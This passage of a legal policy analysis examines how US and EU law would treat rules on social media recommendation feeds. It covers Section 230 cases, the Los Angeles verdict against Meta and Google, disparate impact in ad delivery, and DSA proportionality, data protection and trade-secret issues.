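Courts distinguish claims about posts from claims about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the alleged danger came from the filter and not from anyone's post. A claim about autoplay can be similar, since autoplay may keep a teenager awake even if every video is harmless.

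Recommendations are harder to classify because they combine the platform's software with other people's posts, and appeals courts disagree about them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court relied on *Moody* to treat the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise a mass murderer.

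These cases appear to give platforms a choice of defences. If a feed is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it but Section 230 may not. If it consists only of users' speech, the reverse may be true. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* observes that Davila's order casts doubt on this trade-off. A feed that counts as neither the platform's expression nor the mere publication of users' posts could lose both protections. But platforms could also use Davila's reasoning in their defence, by arguing that a feed with no message of its own contains only what users posted.

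On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal by Meta. It held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The court also refused to stop the states' trial against Meta, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. A platform may therefore have to go through a trial before it can appeal on this point, which gives it a stronger reason to settle even if it expects to win eventually.

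### The Los Angeles verdict and the Alabama settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles court found Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. She said the companies' addictive designs had hooked her as a child (张, 2026, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*). According to testimony, she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She blamed beauty filters and recommended posts for worsening her anxiety about her body.

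The award compensates one person and does not require either company to change its ranking. Because the case covered several features, the award does not show how much of the harm came from recommendations. A judge can overturn a verdict after trial or on appeal, and a verdict does not bind courts in other cases. The influence of this one depends on how many similar claims succeed. Calvert told reporters that a series of such verdicts would force companies to rethink how they design their platforms and deliver content.

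In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

A settlement can require a company to make changes that an award of damages can't. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, but European Commission officials told Martin and other reporters that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case. The officials had an interest in making their case look more ambitious. Their remark does not establish that TikTok must change its ranking in Alabama, so the settlement is a weak precedent for a rule on objectives or signals.

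### Disparate impact and ad outcomes

Limits on ad outcomes raise a different legal problem, because they depend partly on disparate impact, which means liability for unequal results without proof of intent. In a 2015 case against Texas's housing department, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims.

A claimant must show that a particular practice caused the gap. The defendant can then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest, but the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to serve it. For example, if Meta argued that its delivery model makes ads relevant, a claimant could point to the split budgets that Imana and colleagues tested, which usually reached more people at a lower cost.

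The Court also warned that orders imposing racial targets could raise constitutional problems. A hostile judge might liken a limit on the gap between two audiences to a fixed quota, though it is not one. Meta's system reduces this risk by not giving the bidding model individuals' race, while splitting a budget by race would increase it.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review existing court settlements based on that theory. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

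An executive order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act, so tenants, civil rights groups and states can still sue. But federal agencies are unlikely to negotiate another limit like the one in the Meta housing settlement while the order stands. A state that wants such a limit would do better to pass a statute than wait for a federal case.

Input rules are safer here. If a platform feeds race or sex into the model that delivers housing ads, the government can allege intentional unequal treatment, which the order does not affect. The 2022 complaint against Meta alleged this kind of treatment. Such allegations are harder to prove when a model infers the trait from other data.

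### Proportionality in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression, personal data and the freedom to run a business. A law may limit these rights if it has a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and leaves their core intact. A court can therefore judge a feed rule without first deciding whether a feed is speech.

If the Commission ordered TikTok to stop using viewing time, TikTok could argue that a limit on consecutive similar videos would protect users just as well while burdening the company less. The Commission could reply that TikTok already uses dispersion methods for that purpose and that they have failed. The result would depend heavily on evidence, which is another reason to test a signal's effect before banning it.

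The EU's General Court applied this reasoning to the DSA in November 2025, when it dismissed Amazon's challenge to the duties on the largest platforms, including the duty to offer a recommender option without profiling. The court accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to run a business but found the interference justified.

Aiming to protect children doesn't guarantee that a law will survive legal review. France's parliament voted in July 2026 to ban social media for under-15s. The Constitutional Council then blocked the law over problems with free expression, privacy and age checks, according to 张. The proposed KIDS Act is much less restrictive because it changes the feed without excluding anyone, but it also depends on age checks.

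Cost estimates can help defend a rule. For the draft Digital Fairness Act, the Commission puts the annual benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion, including the value of their time, and the continuing cost to companies at €678 million a year. Companies will probably dispute the first figure because it depends on a judgment about how much of people's screen time is wasted.

#### Data protection and trade secrets

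Data protection law supports limits on inputs, because the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. It can obstruct limits on outcomes, because audits for differences between ethnic groups need sensitive data or estimates of it. The GDPR allows a law to authorise the processing of sensitive data for a substantial public interest, with safeguards, so an outcome rule should include that authorisation.

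Trade secret protection mainly affects who may see a formula. EU law lets regulators demand confidential information and obliges them to protect it. Under the DSA, a platform can ask for changes to a researcher's data request if disclosure would expose its trade secrets, but it can't use secrecy to avoid an inspection by the Commission. A duty to publish weights is therefore more vulnerable to a trade-secret challenge than a duty to hand them to an inspector.

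Disclosure rules face a further obstacle in the United States because forcing a company to publish something can violate its right not to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to disclose numerical weights may be easier to defend because it would force companies to express fewer opinions.

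#### Broad and specific duties

The DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks requires only proportionate measures, so proportionality is assessed in each case. A platform can choose its own method and argue that it is enough. The law itself is therefore hard to challenge, but each decision under it is slow and open to dispute.

The KIDS Act would reverse this. To prove a breach of the Act's default on implicit signals, the Commission would only have to show that the signals were on, not that they had harmed anyone. But the default would apply to both a video app with serious problems and a quiet forum for young astronomers, so critics could call it broader than necessary.

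American companies can often ask a judge to block a law before it takes effect. In the EU, a company can rarely challenge legislation directly, because it must show that the law affects it individually. It usually has to wait for a decision or a national case that applies the law. A legally weak EU rule may therefore stay in force for years before a court strikes it down.

### Exposure of the four targets

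The ratings in the table are judgments based on these cases. Several kinds of rule have not yet reached a court.

| Target | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Moderate for feeds, pending the SB 976 appeal; higher for ads | Low |
| Objective functions | High if the state chooses which content to favour; lower if users' own ratings decide | Moderate, because necessity is hard to prove without an agreed measure |
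| Engagement signals | Moderate if the rule ignores topics | Low to moderate, depending on evidence about the signal |
| Outcomes | High for limits on named topics; for ads, federal policy and racial targets are the main risks | Low for risk duties; moderate for audits that need sensitive data |

If Davila is right that maximising engagement is not expressive, a US state may be able to restrict it as an objective. But an order to promote compassionate posts would dictate which messages platforms favour, much as the laws in *Moody* did. A platform could also strengthen its defence by adding editorial standards to its ranking, since the Ninth Circuit considers human editorial direction a reason for protection.

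Outcome limits on feeds also need careful drafting. A cap of three dieting videos a day would probably face strict scrutiny because it depends on the topic. A cap on any long run of similar videos would be easier to defend, but it would interrupt a teenager who wanted to watch ten chess lessons. The rule could let users lift the cap for topics they choose.

A legislator who combines several targets should write each rule so that it can stand alone. When the Ninth Circuit rejected California's like-count rule, it kept the rest of SB 976, partly because the law included a severability clause.
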